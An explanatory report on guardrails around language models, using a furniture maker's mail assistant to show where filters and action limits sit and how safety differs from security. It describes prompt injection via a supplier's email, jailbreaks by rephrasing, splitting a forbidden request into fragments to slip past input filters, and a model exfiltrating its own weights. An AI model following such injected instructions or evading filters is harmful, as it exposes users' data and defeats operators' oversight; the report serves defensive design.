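# Safety and Security Guardrails for Language Models: How They Work and What They Cost

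## What a guardrail is and where it stands in a language model system

A guardrail is a component placed around a large language model that inspects or restricts the system's inputs, outputs or actions, and can block them. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) lists the common kinds: lists of banned phrases, programs that recognise harmful content, a second model that judges whether an output is acceptable, and, for models that run code or operate other software, a monitor that checks each action and can halt the run. Companies install guardrails partly for safety, so that the system does not harm people, and partly for security, so that attackers cannot misuse it.

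### The parts of a deployed system

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces a continuation, piece by piece. The continuation depends on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. The weights encode what the model has learned about language and the world, as well as its tendencies, including a tendency to decline certain requests. Chatting with the model doesn't change its weights. A company that rents a model over the internet can often do little more than send it text and get text back.

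On its own, the model keeps no record of past conversations and cannot send a letter. Ordinary software around the model handles both tasks, and this program is the part that a company builds. For every request, the program assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives at once. The context usually opens with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from whoever runs the application ("You are the mail assistant of a furniture maker. Be brief and polite."). The user's message comes after it, along with earlier turns of the conversation. The program may also add retrieved documents, which are texts fetched from a database, a mailbox or a website because they looked relevant.

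All of this reaches the model as a single run of text. Markers separate the parts, but the model can still follow a stranger's text as if it were an instruction from its owner. The markers also help guardrails. Microsoft tells developers that its guardrails perform better when they can distinguish system input, user input and the assistant's output.

Many systems also have tools, which are functions of other software that the model can request. The model only writes a request in a fixed format, known as a "tool call", and the surrounding program carries it out or rejects it. Ordinary code therefore always sits between the model's request and any resulting action. The *AI threat glossary* from the Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man separates "read-only" assistants, which only generate text, from assistants that connect to apps and data. It reserves "agent" for a system that can plan,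 use tools and take actions such as emailing a user or updating a record.

### One request, from the user's sentence to the sent message

Suppose the furniture maker gives its staff a mail assistant like this, and an employee types, "Answer the timber supplier's last message and confirm the delivery date."

1. The program receives the sentence. It can inspect the sentence before the model processes it, and go no further.
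2. The program assembles the context and passes it to the model, which writes a tool call: search the mailbox for the supplier's latest message. The program can check whether search is a tool the assistant may use, and whether this employee may open that mailbox.
3. The mail server returns the message. The program can inspect it before adding it to the context. Text that nobody in the company wrote enters the system here.
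4. The model processes the longer context and writes another tool call, this time to send a reply, with a recipient and a body. The program can read the body, compare the recipient with a list of known addresses, or hold the call until the employee approves it.
5. The program forwards the call to the mail server. The server can refuse it, for instance because the assistant's account has no right to write to outside addresses.
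6. The model writes a closing line for the employee ("I have confirmed delivery for 14 May"), and the program can inspect that line before showing it.

Commercial products offer much the same checkpoints. Microsoft's *Guardrails overview*, which documents the company's Foundry platform for building AI applications, lists four: user input, tool call, tool response and output. The two tool checkpoints are still in preview. Pydantic's *Input, Output & Tool Guardrails*, the manual for a programming library, covers the same checkpoints and explains that a check can allow the item, block it, redact it, make the model retry or, for a tool call, defer to a person for approval.

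The letter to the supplier leaves the company in a tool call, so it is not part of the output, which Microsoft defines as the final text returned to the user. A company that inspected only the employee's message and the final reply would check "I have confirmed delivery" and miss the letter. Microsoft gives a similar example, in which an agent's guardrail scans user input and output for violent content but does not scan what the agent sends to a tool or what the tool returns. The underlying model's guardrail does not cover them either, because the agent's guardrail fully overrides it.

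Two kinds of attack enter this system at different steps. A jailbreak enters at step 1, as user input designed to make the model produce something the company's policy forbids. For example, an employee whose request for a threatening letter has failed might keep rephrasing it until the model complies. A prompt injection enters at step 3. The supplier's message might contain a line telling the assistant to forward the last ten invoices to a new address, and the model might treat that line as an instruction even though the employee never asked for it.

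People use these two terms loosely. Course notes from Loyola Marymount University call malicious input from the user "direct" prompt injection and instructions hidden in documents, websites or emails "indirect" prompt injection. Here, "prompt injection" means only the indirect kind, where a third party writes the instructions.

### The definition, and five cases that test it

A guardrail is a component outside the model's weights that inspects or restricts inputs, outputs or actions and can stop them. Changing one of these, for example by blacking out an account number, counts as stopping the original. A safeguard is not a guardrail if it is part of the weights or cannot stop anything.

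A trained refusal is not a guardrail in this sense, because it happens inside the model. If the model declines to write the threatening letter, the refusal comes from its weights and not from a separate component. OWASP, a non-profit project that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, acknowledges in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* that such training can work well but says it doesn't guarantee that the model will always behave as trained. OWASP therefore asks developers for guardrails "outside of the LLM itself".

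An instruction in the system prompt is harder to classify, because it lies outside the weights but is only text in the context and can't block anything if the model doesn't follow it. OWASP gives the example of a bank's chatbot whose system prompt states a transaction limit of $5,000 a day. A customer who persuades the model to ignore that sentence can exceed the limit unless something else enforces it, such as a check in the bank's payment software. That check is a guardrail, whatever the prompt contains. OWASP advises against treating a system prompt as a secret or using it as a security control. Both the example and the advice come from the 2025 list. OWASP (2026) issued a new edition in August, which, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, gives the category the broader name "hidden context exposure".

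The same sentence can, however, become part of a guardrail if a program acts on the result. OpenAI's *How to use guardrails*, an undated developer guide with sample code for the older model GPT-4o mini, gives an example. The sample program sends each user question to the model twice, in parallel. One request gets an ordinary answer. The other includes an instruction to reply only "allowed" if the topic is cats or dogs, and only "not_allowed" otherwise. When a user wants to talk about horses, the model replies "not_allowed", and the program cancels the ordinary answer and returns a fixed message. If the developer had only put "discuss only cats and dogs" in the main system prompt, no program would have been checking the topic and cancelling the answer.

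A banned-word list is a guardrail under this definition. For example, the furniture maker's program might refuse to send any email that contains the code name of an unannounced product. The list is crude, since an email that describes the product without naming it will pass. It still counts because the definition depends on where a component stands and what it can do, not on how well it works.

A log that someone reads the next day is not a guardrail, even if it sits outside the model's weights and records every message, because the messages have already been sent. Logs are useful for finding out what went wrong and for improving the checks, and some products do list them as guardrails. LiteLLM, which relays requests to language models, lets developers set up a guardrail in a "logging_only" mode, according to its manual page *Microsoft Purview Guardrail*. Microsoft's "annotate" setting is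 harder to classify. It attaches a finding to the text without blocking it, so the text is stopped only if the developer's program reads the finding in time and acts on it. For agents, Microsoft offers only "annotate and block".

A tool permission is a guardrail even though it doesn't judge text. If the assistant's account can read mail but not send it, nothing the employee, the supplier or the model writes can make it send a message. OWASP says controls of this kind should be enforced in a "deterministic, auditable manner" and never delegated to the model. In this report, they are called "action limits", and a guardrail that judges text and then passes, blocks or changes it is called a "filter".

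### Verdicts and errors

Many filters are classifiers, programs that sort items into categories, usually by giving each item a score. IBM's filter for hate speech, abuse and profanity is an example. *What are AI guardrails?* (Krantz and Jonker, 2025) describes this kind of filter as checking input and output sentence by sentence and either blocking what it flags or replacing it with a notice.

Somebody has to set a threshold, the score above which (or, in some products, at which) the filter blocks. OpenAI's guide adds such a filter to its pet assistant, under a policy that permits general advice about cats and dogs but no recommendations of particular breeds. A model scores each answer from 1 to 5 for breed advice, and the program blocks anything that scores 3 or more. Krantz and Jonker give the general rule that a lower threshold catches more but flags more safe content, and a higher one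 lets more through. Product labels can be confusing. Microsoft's "Low" setting flags content of low severity and everything worse, which makes it the strictest setting, yet the company's table describes it as "least restrictive".

A false positive is a permitted item that the filter blocks. OpenAI's demonstration seems to contain one. According to the guide, the question "What is some advice you can give to a new dog owner?" should pass both checks, but the printed result shows the answer blocked with a score of exactly 3. The guide does not print the answer, so it may have named breeds, in which case the filter was right to block it. A false negative is a forbidden item that the filter passes, as when the supplier's message gets through at step 3 as harmless business mail despite its hidden instruction. OpenAI would accept a few false negatives in the pet assistant, where the worst outcome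 is that somebody buys the wrong dog, but recommends a very low threshold against jailbreaks, where the damage could be much greater.

Over-refusal is the refusal of legitimate requests. For example, a filter may block an employee's request for a summary of a warning about fraudulent invoices because the warning quotes language that the filter is designed to detect. The term overlaps with "false positive" but covers more, since the model can refuse the same request because of its training, with no filter involved.

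### Other uses of the word

Some definitions of a guardrail include changes to the model's weights. Krantz and Jonker, writing for IBM, count cleaned training data and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) as guardrails, along with access controls, encryption, monitoring and logging, and they call corporate governance a "zeroth" guardrail. They compare guardrails to highway barriers, which "don't slow the car down", though their article also lists delay among the difficulties. OpenAI's guide uses a narrower term, "detective controls". In security work, a detective control notices trouble and a preventive control stops it, so the term understates what the guide's own code does, which includes canceling answers. Elsewhere, the guide says that input guardrails act as a "preventative control".

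Research papers mostly distinguish controls around the model from those inside it. *SoK* (2025), a survey of privacy technologies for AI, describes guardrails as intermediaries between users and the model. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) contrasts controls inside the model with "wrapper-level filters" around it, which developers can update easily. In *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, François, Péran and colleagues (2025) map the safety tools available for open models, with separate columns for model tuning, filtering and monitoring. They leave out refusal training, reasoning that most such methods are not specific to safety. Using "guardrail" only for controls outside the model also makes guardrails easier to evaluate, because one can switch a filter off and measure the difference on the same model, whereas removing a trained refusal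 changes the weights and so means comparing two models.

Information security has used a related device, the guard, since the late 1970s. NIST, the US standards institute, defines it as a computer system that acts as a gateway between two information systems under different security policies and is trusted to mediate data transfers between them. A guard controls the content that crosses, whereas a firewall, as NIST defines it, limits access between networks. Early guards removed secrets from material leaving classified systems, and one sent outgoing email to a human reviewer. A later mail guard checked addresses against a list and also checked security labels, attachment types and digital signatures.

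The furniture maker's check at step 4 does a very similar job, but the two differ greatly in how much anyone can prove about them. Engineers keep the critical part of a guard small so that outsiders can verify that it works even under attack. A tool permission can come close to that standard, but a filter that is a language model cannot, because nobody can inspect its billions of weights and confirm how it will handle the next message.

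### Why "mechanical stopgap" fits

A guardrail is a "mechanical stopgap" for the model it surrounds. It is mechanical because it works whether or not the model behaves as intended. At step 4, the model may have followed the injected line and written a mail with ten invoices attached, but the mail is not sent if the recipient is not on the list. Word lists and permissions are strictly independent of the model in this way. A guard model, which is a language model used as a filter, is a partial exception. OpenAI warns that such a filter has the same vulnerabilities as the model it checks, and that one injection could get past both.

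"Stopgap" means that the device covers a weakness that remains in the model. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), which argues for detecting harm inside the model instead, objects that external filters have no access to the model's internal workings and check the response only after the attack has succeeded. The attack has succeeded against the model by then, but the invoices have not yet left the system, so the filter can still stop them. The paper also concedes that external filters are the best option for anyone with only "black box" access, which includes the furniture maker if it rents its model.

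SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that prompt injection is still at the top of OWASP's list in the 2026 edition. So if the furniture maker later connects the same assistant to its payment system and forgets to put a check on the new tool, a line in a supplier's message could cause the assistant to move money.

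## How safety guardrails differ from security guardrails

The furniture maker's mail assistant can fail in two very different ways. It might mistakenly tell a customer that a varnish is fit for a baby's cot, or it might forward ten invoices to a stranger because a supplier's message contained an instruction to do so. Most engineers would call the first a safety problem and the second a security problem. The distinction affects how they should test a guardrail, because a check that catches nearly all of the model's own mistakes may stop almost nobody who is trying to get past it. Researchers disagree about where to draw the line, and the two proposals below classify several important cases differently.

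### Two ways of drawing the line

Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, distinguish safety from security by what each protects. Safety means preventing harm that a system might do to the world outside it, while security means protecting the system from outsiders who want to damage or exploit it. The varnish advice endangers a child, who is outside the system, so preventing it is a matter of safety.

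The distinction between safety and security comes from older industries. In aviation, safety covers the standards for aircraft and the procedures for operating them, while security covers passenger screening and the locks on cockpit doors. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (Zhao, 2026) repeats a shorter version from the researchers Bloomfield and Rushby, in which safety concerns what the system may do to its environment and security concerns what the environment may do to the system.

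For security, Qi and colleagues use the three traditional properties of information security. Confidentiality means keeping restricted information from people who have no right to it, such as a rival who wants the customer list. Integrity means the system does its intended job without unauthorised manipulation, so jailbreaks and prompt injections are both attacks on integrity. Availability means the system works when users need it, which an attacker can prevent by flooding it with dummy requests.

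In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) instead distinguish the two by intent. They define AI safety as a system's property of avoiding "unintended harmful outcomes" to individuals, environments or institutions, even when its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use are uncertain. AI security is the property of withstanding "intentional attacks" on the system's data, algorithms or operations. In their account, a security problem requires something of value, an adversary who wants to get at it, and a weakness the adversary can exploit. By these definitions, the varnish advice is a safety failure because nobody intended it, while the forwarded invoices are a security failure because an attacker wanted them forwarded.

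The two proposals usually agree, because accidents tend to hurt people outside the system and attackers tend to target the system itself. Qi and colleagues also take intent into account, observing that safety research has mostly studied accidents and security research mostly adversaries. The proposals conflict when an attacker uses the system to hurt somebody else. In that case, Qi and colleagues count the attack as a security failure, because it breaks some property of the system, and the outside harm that follows as a safety matter, so they call security a frequent precondition of safety.

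### A checksum and an authentication code

Lin and colleagues explain their distinction with an example in which Alice sends Bob a message. At first, the only danger is random noise on the line, which may change a few characters.

1. Alice puts her message, m, through a public formula called a cyclic redundancy check, or CRC. The result is a short number, S = CRC(m), known as a checksum.
2. She sends both m and S.
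3. Bob receives a message m′, which may or may not be what Alice wrote. He computes CRC(m′) and compares it with S. If the two numbers differ, something changed on the way.

As a much cruder example, suppose the checksum is the last digit of the sum of all digits in the message. For "Deliver 350 planks", Alice's checksum is 8, because 3 + 5 + 0 = 8. If noise turns 350 into 950, Bob's sum is 14, so his checksum is 4. It doesn't match Alice's, so he asks her to send the message again.

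Now suppose an adversary, Eve, intercepts the message and deliberately changes 350 to 950. She knows the formula as well as Alice does, so she works out that the new checksum is 4 and sends it with the altered message. Bob's check passes, and he delivers 600 planks too many. The checksum has no defect that Alice could repair, because it is designed to detect accidental changes, not deliberate ones.

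Alice needs a message authentication code, or MAC, to protect against Eve. She computes S = MAC(m, k), where k is a secret key that only she and Bob have, and Bob repeats the computation with the same key. Eve can still change the message, but without k she can't produce the matching S for her version. She can also still read Alice's message, so Alice has to encrypt it if she wants to keep it private.

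A 32-bit CRC is nearly perfect against random noise, missing roughly one in four billion garbled messages, but it is useless against Eve because she can recompute the checksum for any message she alters. The authentication code detects both noise and tampering.

The comparison makes guardrails look better than they are in one respect, because a filter that judges the meaning of text has no counterpart to the key k. The supplier with a hidden instruction writes in the same English as every other supplier, so the filter has to tell them apart by what they wrote.

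### Average failure and worst case

The checksum's two failure rates come from two different calculations. When the danger is accidents, the natural measure is an average over ordinary use:

average failure = Σ p(x) · L(x)

Here x runs over all the messages that might arrive, p(x) is the share of ordinary traffic that each one makes up, and L(x) is the damage it does, which is zero whenever the guardrail stops it. When the danger is an attacker, the measure is a maximum:

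worst-case failure = max L(x), over every x that the attacker is able to send

The formula no longer includes the shares p(x), because the attacker picks the message. Qi and colleagues describe safety work as minimising the average loss, and security work as a "minimax" game in which the defender tries to minimise the largest loss an adversary can cause. In their example, ordinary users might trigger a failure by chance once in a million times, while an attacker who controls the route to that failure can exploit it every time.

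Suppose the furniture maker's input filter has a bug that lets through any message with an attachment in one obsolete file format, and one in a million messages from honest users has such an attachment. If each failure does damage of 1, the bug adds 0.000001 to the average damage per message and raises the maximum to 1. A team that worries only about accidents can reasonably leave the bug until next year and work on more common problems, but a team that worries about attackers has to fix it now. Even after the repair, the second team doesn't know that the maximum has fallen, because there may be another bug like it.

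Safety and security guardrails are therefore tested differently. To estimate a safety guardrail's average failure rate, the furniture maker can take 10,000 ordinary messages, count the failures and report a rate with a margin of error. The main risk is that the sample stops resembling the traffic, for instance because the company opens a branch in Portugal and the filter has only handled English. Severity also has to count, as Zhao points out, citing the international standards guide that defines risk as a combination of probability and severity. For example, a one-in-a-million accident with the varnish could matter more than a hundred wrong delivery dates.

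None of this measures the worst case, which requires someone to attack the filter, watch how it responds and try again. An attacker with unlimited attempts is more dangerous than one with a single attempt. A fixed list of last year's attacks becomes outdated because attackers keep changing their methods. If testers find no way past the filter, other testers, or the same ones with more time, might still find one.

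According to Qi and colleagues, security researchers mark a defence down heavily once a single adaptive attack gets past it. This standard suits researchers testing whether a defence holds in principle, but it is too coarse for a company deciding what to buy. For the furniture maker, a bypass that takes a specialist a month is a much smaller problem than one that takes an employee a minute.

A guardrail can be worth keeping even if attackers can beat it. The furniture maker's banned-word list stops a careless employee but not one who is determined to leak. It scores well on average and close to zero in the worst case, but it is still useful because some employees are careless. Qi and colleagues make the same argument for trained refusals and for input and output filters, which they think reduce accidental harm even though jailbreaks get around them. They cite a 2019 finding by Hendrycks and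 Dietterich that an image-recognition defence attackers had already bypassed still made the program noticeably better at coping with ordinary image faults.

Improving resistance to attacks can also worsen performance on ordinary inputs. Adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them, often lowers the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. Similarly, lowering an email filter's threshold to catch disguised attacks makes it flag more legitimate mail.

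### Five hard cases

The table applies both criteria to five cases.

| Case | Judged by what is protected | Judged by intent |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives a patient wrong medical advice | Safety: the patient is outside the system | Safety: nobody meant it |
| The mail assistant puts one customer's home address in a letter to another | Unclear: the customer is outside the system, but confidentiality is a security property | Safety: nobody meant it |
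| A user jailbreaks a model to get weapons information | Both: the attack defeats the guardrail, and the information may hurt people outside | Security: the user attacks on purpose |
| A web page makes an agent send out its owner's files | Security: an outsider subverts the system and takes its data | Security: whoever wrote the page planned it |
| An agent enters another company's system unprompted | Safety for the agent's operator, security for the company whose system it enters | Safety, unless the agent itself counts as an adversary |

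No one disputes that wrong medical advice is a safety problem and the malicious web page is a security problem. Lin and colleagues also use wrong medical advice as an example of a safety problem, and they pair it with prompt injection as an example of a security problem.

The misdirected home address is harder to classify. Confidentiality, as Qi and colleagues describe it, fails whenever restricted information reaches someone without a right to it, even if nobody sought it, and that happened here. But their general description of security refers to malicious actors, and this case has none. Judged by intent, this is clearly a safety failure, but that label doesn't help the company much. If an address can slip out by accident, someone could also extract one deliberately, so the furniture maker needs both to check a sample of its outgoing letters and to have someone try to extract addresses.

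The jailbreak involves security under all the criteria, but they differ on whether it also involves safety. They differ much more if the user simply asks for the weapons information, without a jailbreak, and the model supplies it. Judged by what is protected, this is purely a safety failure, because nobody has broken anything in the system and the possible victims are outside it. Read literally, the intent definitions count it as neither a safety nor a security failure. It isn't a safety failure because the user intends the harm, and it isn't a security failure because the user hasn't attacked the system's data, algorithms or operations. Lin and colleagues don't resolve this. Their overview of chatbots puts avoiding "inherently harmful instructions" under safety and preventing "intentional misuse" under security, so the same filter against weapons information could count as either. They also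 note that the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 counts malicious use as a safety risk.

Part of the difficulty is that the definition doesn't specify whose intention counts. Lin and colleagues describe the crash of a hijacked self-driving car as a safety failure caused by a security breach. The hijacker may well have wanted the crash. It is unintended only from the carmaker's point of view, as is the result of nearly every attack.

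The agent that breaks into another company raises the question of who can be an adversary. Lin and colleagues list hackers, criminal organisations, agents of states and malicious insiders, all of whom are people. If only people count, the break-in is an accident. For the company, however, it is plainly an intrusion, and the defences that would have stopped it are the same ones that stop human intruders. Distinguishing safety from security by what is protected is clearer here, provided one says whose system is meant.

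Intent is also hard to use in practice because a guardrail can't observe it. A novelist, a prankster and a blackmailer can all request a threatening letter in the same words. Qi and colleagues concede that the boundary between ordinary and adversarial use is unclear, since some people give a system provocative inputs out of curiosity or for fun. They mention Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which failed in 2016 after users provoked it in this way.

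### When a broken guardrail does no harm

Some critics think jailbreaks get much more attention than they deserve. Their usual example is a jailbroken model that explains how to build a bomb. They argue that the explanation is naive and impractical, so it puts nobody in greater danger and the guardrail's failure doesn't matter.

Qi and colleagues argue from the security side that a guardrail is a critical property of the system, and that if an attacker can break it, that is a security failure whatever text the model produces. They use "guardrail" for trained refusals as well as for filters. Security researchers routinely study a break separately from the damage it does. This is useful because models keep getting more capable, so an attack that yields a useless answer today may yield a useful one from a later model. In 2024, Qi and colleagues judged the hazards from jailbroken models to be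 moderate and expected them to grow.

Some evidence supports the critics. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examines how good jailbroken answers are. Because bomb instructions are hard to grade, the researchers made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, in subjects such as mathematics and biology, and then tried eight representative jailbreaks on five sets of questions. Every jailbreak got past the refusals on mathematics. However, the jailbroken answers were consistently worse than the same models' normal answers, with accuracy falling by as much as 92 per cent. The experiment tested refusals by the model itself, so it doesn't directly show what happens to an answer that gets past a separate filter.

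*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system of filters and the attempts of testers to break it. Most of the testers who got past the input filter did so by rewording their questions, and the answers they got often lacked necessary detail. Some of these answers still scored highly because the grading scheme gave credit for certain key words. When the researchers read such answers by hand, they found many that looked harmful but would not have enabled anyone to carry out the act. The researchers have an interest in that conclusion, since every breach they can discount makes their filters look better, and they report "many" rather than a rate. Still, the flaw they found in the grading is plausible, and it would inflate the number of breaches in any study that graded this way.

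The critics are right that a count of successful jailbreaks is a poor estimate of harm, and a test should report how useful the forbidden answers were as well as how often they appeared. But the count does measure whether the guardrail can be bypassed, which the furniture maker needs to know before it replaces its model with a more capable one next year.

The objection is also limited to cases where the attacker wants something the model must work out, because the quality is lost in that step. In the prompt injection case, the attacker wants ten invoices that already exist, so the assistant attaches the files with no loss of quality.

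### How the EU code files filters and weights

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission, its safety and security chapter applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models. The furniture maker is not one of them, but the provider of its model might be.

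The chapter has separate commitments for "safety mitigations" and "security mitigations". The safety list includes monitoring and filtering a model's inputs and outputs, along with cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and limiting access to vetted users. The security commitment covers the model's weights (the code calls them parameters) and the physical infrastructure that holds them, and aims to prevent theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release. It ends once the provider publishes the weights for download or securely deletes them, and it never applies to a model less capable than one whose weights anybody can already download.

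This division depends much more on what is protected than on intent. Safety mitigations must be sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, and the code lists jailbreaking as an example. A jailbreak filter is therefore a safety mitigation in Europe, although classifying by intent would put it under security. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the text, also contains an appendix that requires providers to test how well these mitigations work under attack, including whether anyone has circumvented or deactivated them, so the filter still needs worst-case testing.

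Security guardrails also cover some accidents. The code's glossary counts "accidental model leakage" among insider threats. The same entry includes hostile operations by AI models, such as a model copying its own weights out of secure storage. The code therefore includes models as possible adversaries, while the list given by Lin and colleagues does not. Its remedy is a sandbox, a closed environment in which the model can run code without reaching anything else. The sandbox is listed under security because it protects the weights, but one that blocks network access to keep a model from sending its weights out would also keep an agent from entering another company's system.

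Safety and security guardrails both include filters. The general security measures include email filtering, which keeps suspicious attachments and fraudulent messages away from the provider's staff. It works much like the check that the furniture maker runs on a supplier's message. The code classifies the two filters differently because the first protects the weights from theft and the second keeps a model from doing damage.

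The code is unusually specific about the adversary when it covers protection of the weights. Providers must state which attackers their measures should withstand, including "non-state external threats". The glossary defines these as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to a million euros on one operation, with their own attack infrastructure but no existing access to the target. Engineers can design and test against this description. The passage on filters is less specific and mentions only "adversarial pressure", with two examples, though under the evaluation rules, providers must match the abilities of the people likely to misuse the model.

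### A device, or a job for the device

The EU's two email filters suggest that "safety" and "security" describe what a guardrail is for and whom it has to withstand, and the hard cases support this. An output filter might check outgoing letters for home addresses. On Monday, the assistant pastes in the wrong customer's address by mistake, and the filter blocks the letter. On Tuesday, a planted line in a supplier's message makes the assistant write the same letter, and the filter blocks it again. The filter's code is the same on both days, but it serves as a safety guardrail on Monday and a security guardrail on Tuesday.

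However, Monday's success is only limited evidence that the filter will work on Tuesday. It suggests that the filter recognises addresses written the way customers normally write them. Tuesday's attacker can ask for the address in another form, and Monday's result is no evidence of whether the filter would recognise that.

Lin and colleagues appear to take the other view, since they classify "content moderation filters" as a safety mechanism and "input sanitization" as a security mechanism. These labels are better read as describing typical uses, because they also warn that attackers can defeat content filters and that an emergency shutdown, which they classify as a safety device, needs protection against tampering.

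A guardrail's design does limit which adversaries it can withstand. Using a checksum for security, for example, doesn't turn it into an authentication code. This is a reason to name the adversary, which the label "security guardrail" doesn't do. A vendor who uses that label has told the furniture maker what the product is meant for, but the furniture maker still has to find out whether it withstands a patient attacker or only a list of known tricks.

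Some guardrails provide both safety and security. If the assistant's account doesn't have permission to send mail, it can't send a message written by mistake or one planted by an attacker, and the company doesn't need to tell the two apart.

In this report, a safety guardrail is meant to prevent harm in ordinary use, and a security guardrail must withstand someone trying to defeat it. One component can be both, in which case it needs both tests. These definitions make jailbreaks much easier to classify. As the EU code says, a jailbreak filter protects people outside the system, but it also faces persistent users, so its average failure rate is not enough to judge it by. A usable specification for the address filter might be that no customer's address reaches another customer, whether through the assistant's mistake or through instructions planted in incoming mail. Employees copying addresses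 out by hand would be outside its scope.

### Languages with one word for both

English has separate words for safety and security, but some languages use one word for both. Chinese has *anquan* and Russian has *bezopasnost*, and Spiekermann finds the same in German, Spanish, Portuguese and Swedish. Even with two words, engineers have not agreed on what each means. *The SEMA referential framework* (Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet, 2010) compared definitions of the two terms in the power grid, nuclear generation and telecommunications, and found them inconsistent and overlapping.

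Qi and colleagues describe how nuclear diplomacy was complicated by languages that have a single word for safety and security. American officials often found it easier to share safety technology than security technology with other countries, because details of how a country guards its nuclear sites can reveal weaknesses. When a partner's language had only one word, they first had to specify which kind they were offering. Talks about "AI safety" could cause similar confusion if only one side uses the term to include protection against attackers. In February 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, with its work centred on national security and criminal misuse.

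Zhao, who teaches at Wuhan University, proposes that Chinese engineers keep *anquan* for safety and use *anbao*, a word familiar from diplomatic and police work, for security. Laws and existing standards would keep their names. He worries more about what reviewers forget to ask than about translation. In his example, a company claims that its self-driving car has a countermeasure for every identified hazard, but an attacker could bypass the signature check on software updates and install a version that changes how the car perceives the road. If the review documents call this simply an *anquan* problem, the reviewers may ask whether the list of hazards is complete and never ask for an analysis of possible attackers or evidence that the signature check works.

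Something similar has happened in English, which has both words. Makers of medical devices in the United States already had to manage safety risks under federal rules, but the Food and Drug Administration issued separate guidance in 2014 to make sure they considered cybersecurity, and Congress followed with a law in 2022. Qi and colleagues also searched a 2023 technical report on one of Meta's Llama models and found the word "safety" 299 times and "security" five times. None of those five uses was in a passage about attacks on the model.

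## Where input and output filters are placed

A filter can check only the text it receives, so its position determines which failures it can catch. In the furniture maker's mail assistant, a filter can check the employee's message, the supplier's mail before it enters the context, the tool call that would send the reply, or the model's answer during or after generation.

NeMo Guardrails, a programming library from NVIDIA, lets developers put filters in all of these places. The developer lists the checks, called "rails", in a configuration file, and the library runs each one at the appropriate stage. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration* sorts them into five kinds: input rails for the user's message, retrieval rails for documents fetched from a knowledge base, dialog rails that steer the conversation, execution rails for tool calls, and output rails for the model's text. According to NVIDIA's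 *Guardrail Types*, input and output rails are the most common.

### The user's message

An input filter checks a request before the model runs, so stopping a request here uses the least computation. For safety, the filter can catch an employee's request for a threatening letter. For security, it can look for jailbreaks, which enter the system at this point. It can also mask personal data. If the furniture maker rents its model, masking a customer's phone number here keeps it from the model's provider.

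An input filter has no access to the model's answer. Suppose a customer asks, "Is your clear varnish all right for a baby's cot?" The question is harmless, and the danger arises only if the model wrongly says yes. The filter could prevent that only by blocking every question the model might get wrong, which would include most useful questions.

Attackers can exploit the same gap. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic's follow-up to *Constitutional Classifiers*, describes testers who got past an input filter by scattering fragments of a forbidden request through harmless material. The filter missed the request because it did not exist in complete form until the model put the fragments together.

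The developer also has to decide how much of the conversation the filter reads. OpenAI has seen customers use filters that consider only the latest message, because a long conversation can confuse the model that judges it. Such a filter will probably miss a request that someone spreads over several messages.

### Retrieved documents and tool results

A filter on the supplier's mail can stop a prompt injection before it reaches the model. It can also improve safety, for instance by removing an outdated data sheet about varnish. But ordinary business mail is full of instructions, such as "Please forward this to your accounts department," and a filter that processes only the mail can't check them against what the employee asked the assistant to do.

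Developers can easily overlook the need to filter tool results because they think of "input" as whatever the user types. NVIDIA's *Tools Integration with the NeMo Guardrails Library* warns that the library's input rails don't check tool results, which are trusted by default. In NVIDIA's demonstration, a fictional customer database returns a violent phrase instead of a client number. Without filters, the phrase typically appears in the answer. Adding an input filter doesn't prevent this, because the user only asked for a share price. When an output filter is added as well, the user gets a refusal.

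NVIDIA recommends output filters. These work against offensive phrases in the model's answer, but they don't stop the model from sending out invoices when a hidden instruction in a supplier's email makes it do so, because it sends them through a tool call, not in its answer.

A newer, experimental part of NeMo does check tool results, but only their form. NVIDIA's *Tool Calling* explains that each result must match an earlier call by the model and carry the right tool name, but that nothing checks the content for harm. The developer can add a separate check for that. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* describes a way to submit text to NeMo's filters without generating an answer, and the furniture maker's program could submit each incoming mail this way before adding it to the context.

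### The proposed tool call

When the model writes a tool call to send the reply, a filter can check the exact recipient and text before anything leaves the company. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says that guardrails around the model alone leave a gap here, because the model has already generated the call but nothing has verified that it is safe to carry out. A filter at this point can serve security by keeping stolen invoices from being sent, and safety by stopping a letter to the wrong customer.

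NeMo's experimental check on tool calls again checks only form. It blocks a call to a tool the developer never declared, or a call that lacks a required argument. An email that sends ten invoices to a stranger passes because it has a recipient and a body. NVIDIA also notes that a response consisting only of tool calls skips the output filters for text. If the furniture maker relied on those filters to inspect its emails, they would miss any email the assistant sent without also writing a text reply.

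Developers can write their own content checks for tool calls. OpenAI's *Guardrails*, part of the manual for the company's agent-building toolkit, includes a sample check that rejects any call whose text contains "sk-", the opening characters of many secret access keys. The check would also reject harmless text that contains those characters, such as "desk-height".

A check attached to a tool runs every time the model calls that tool, but some built-in tools don't support these checks, including the one that runs commands on a computer. When several agents work in a chain, the toolkit's ordinary input filter runs only for the first agent, and its output filter runs only for the agent that produces the final answer. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* therefore advises developers to put checks next to the tool that has the real-world effect.

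A filter on the tool call may still be unable to determine whether the employee wanted the action. Employees sometimes ask an assistant to forward ten invoices to a new address, for example when the company changes accountants. The filter can account for this only if the program gives it the employee's request as well as the call.

### The finished answer

An output filter on the finished answer receives every word the user would see, so it can catch the bad varnish advice even though the question was harmless. Some output filters compare the answer with the retrieved documents to find claims the model made up. Others are used for security and look for passwords, customers' addresses or links to fraudulent websites.

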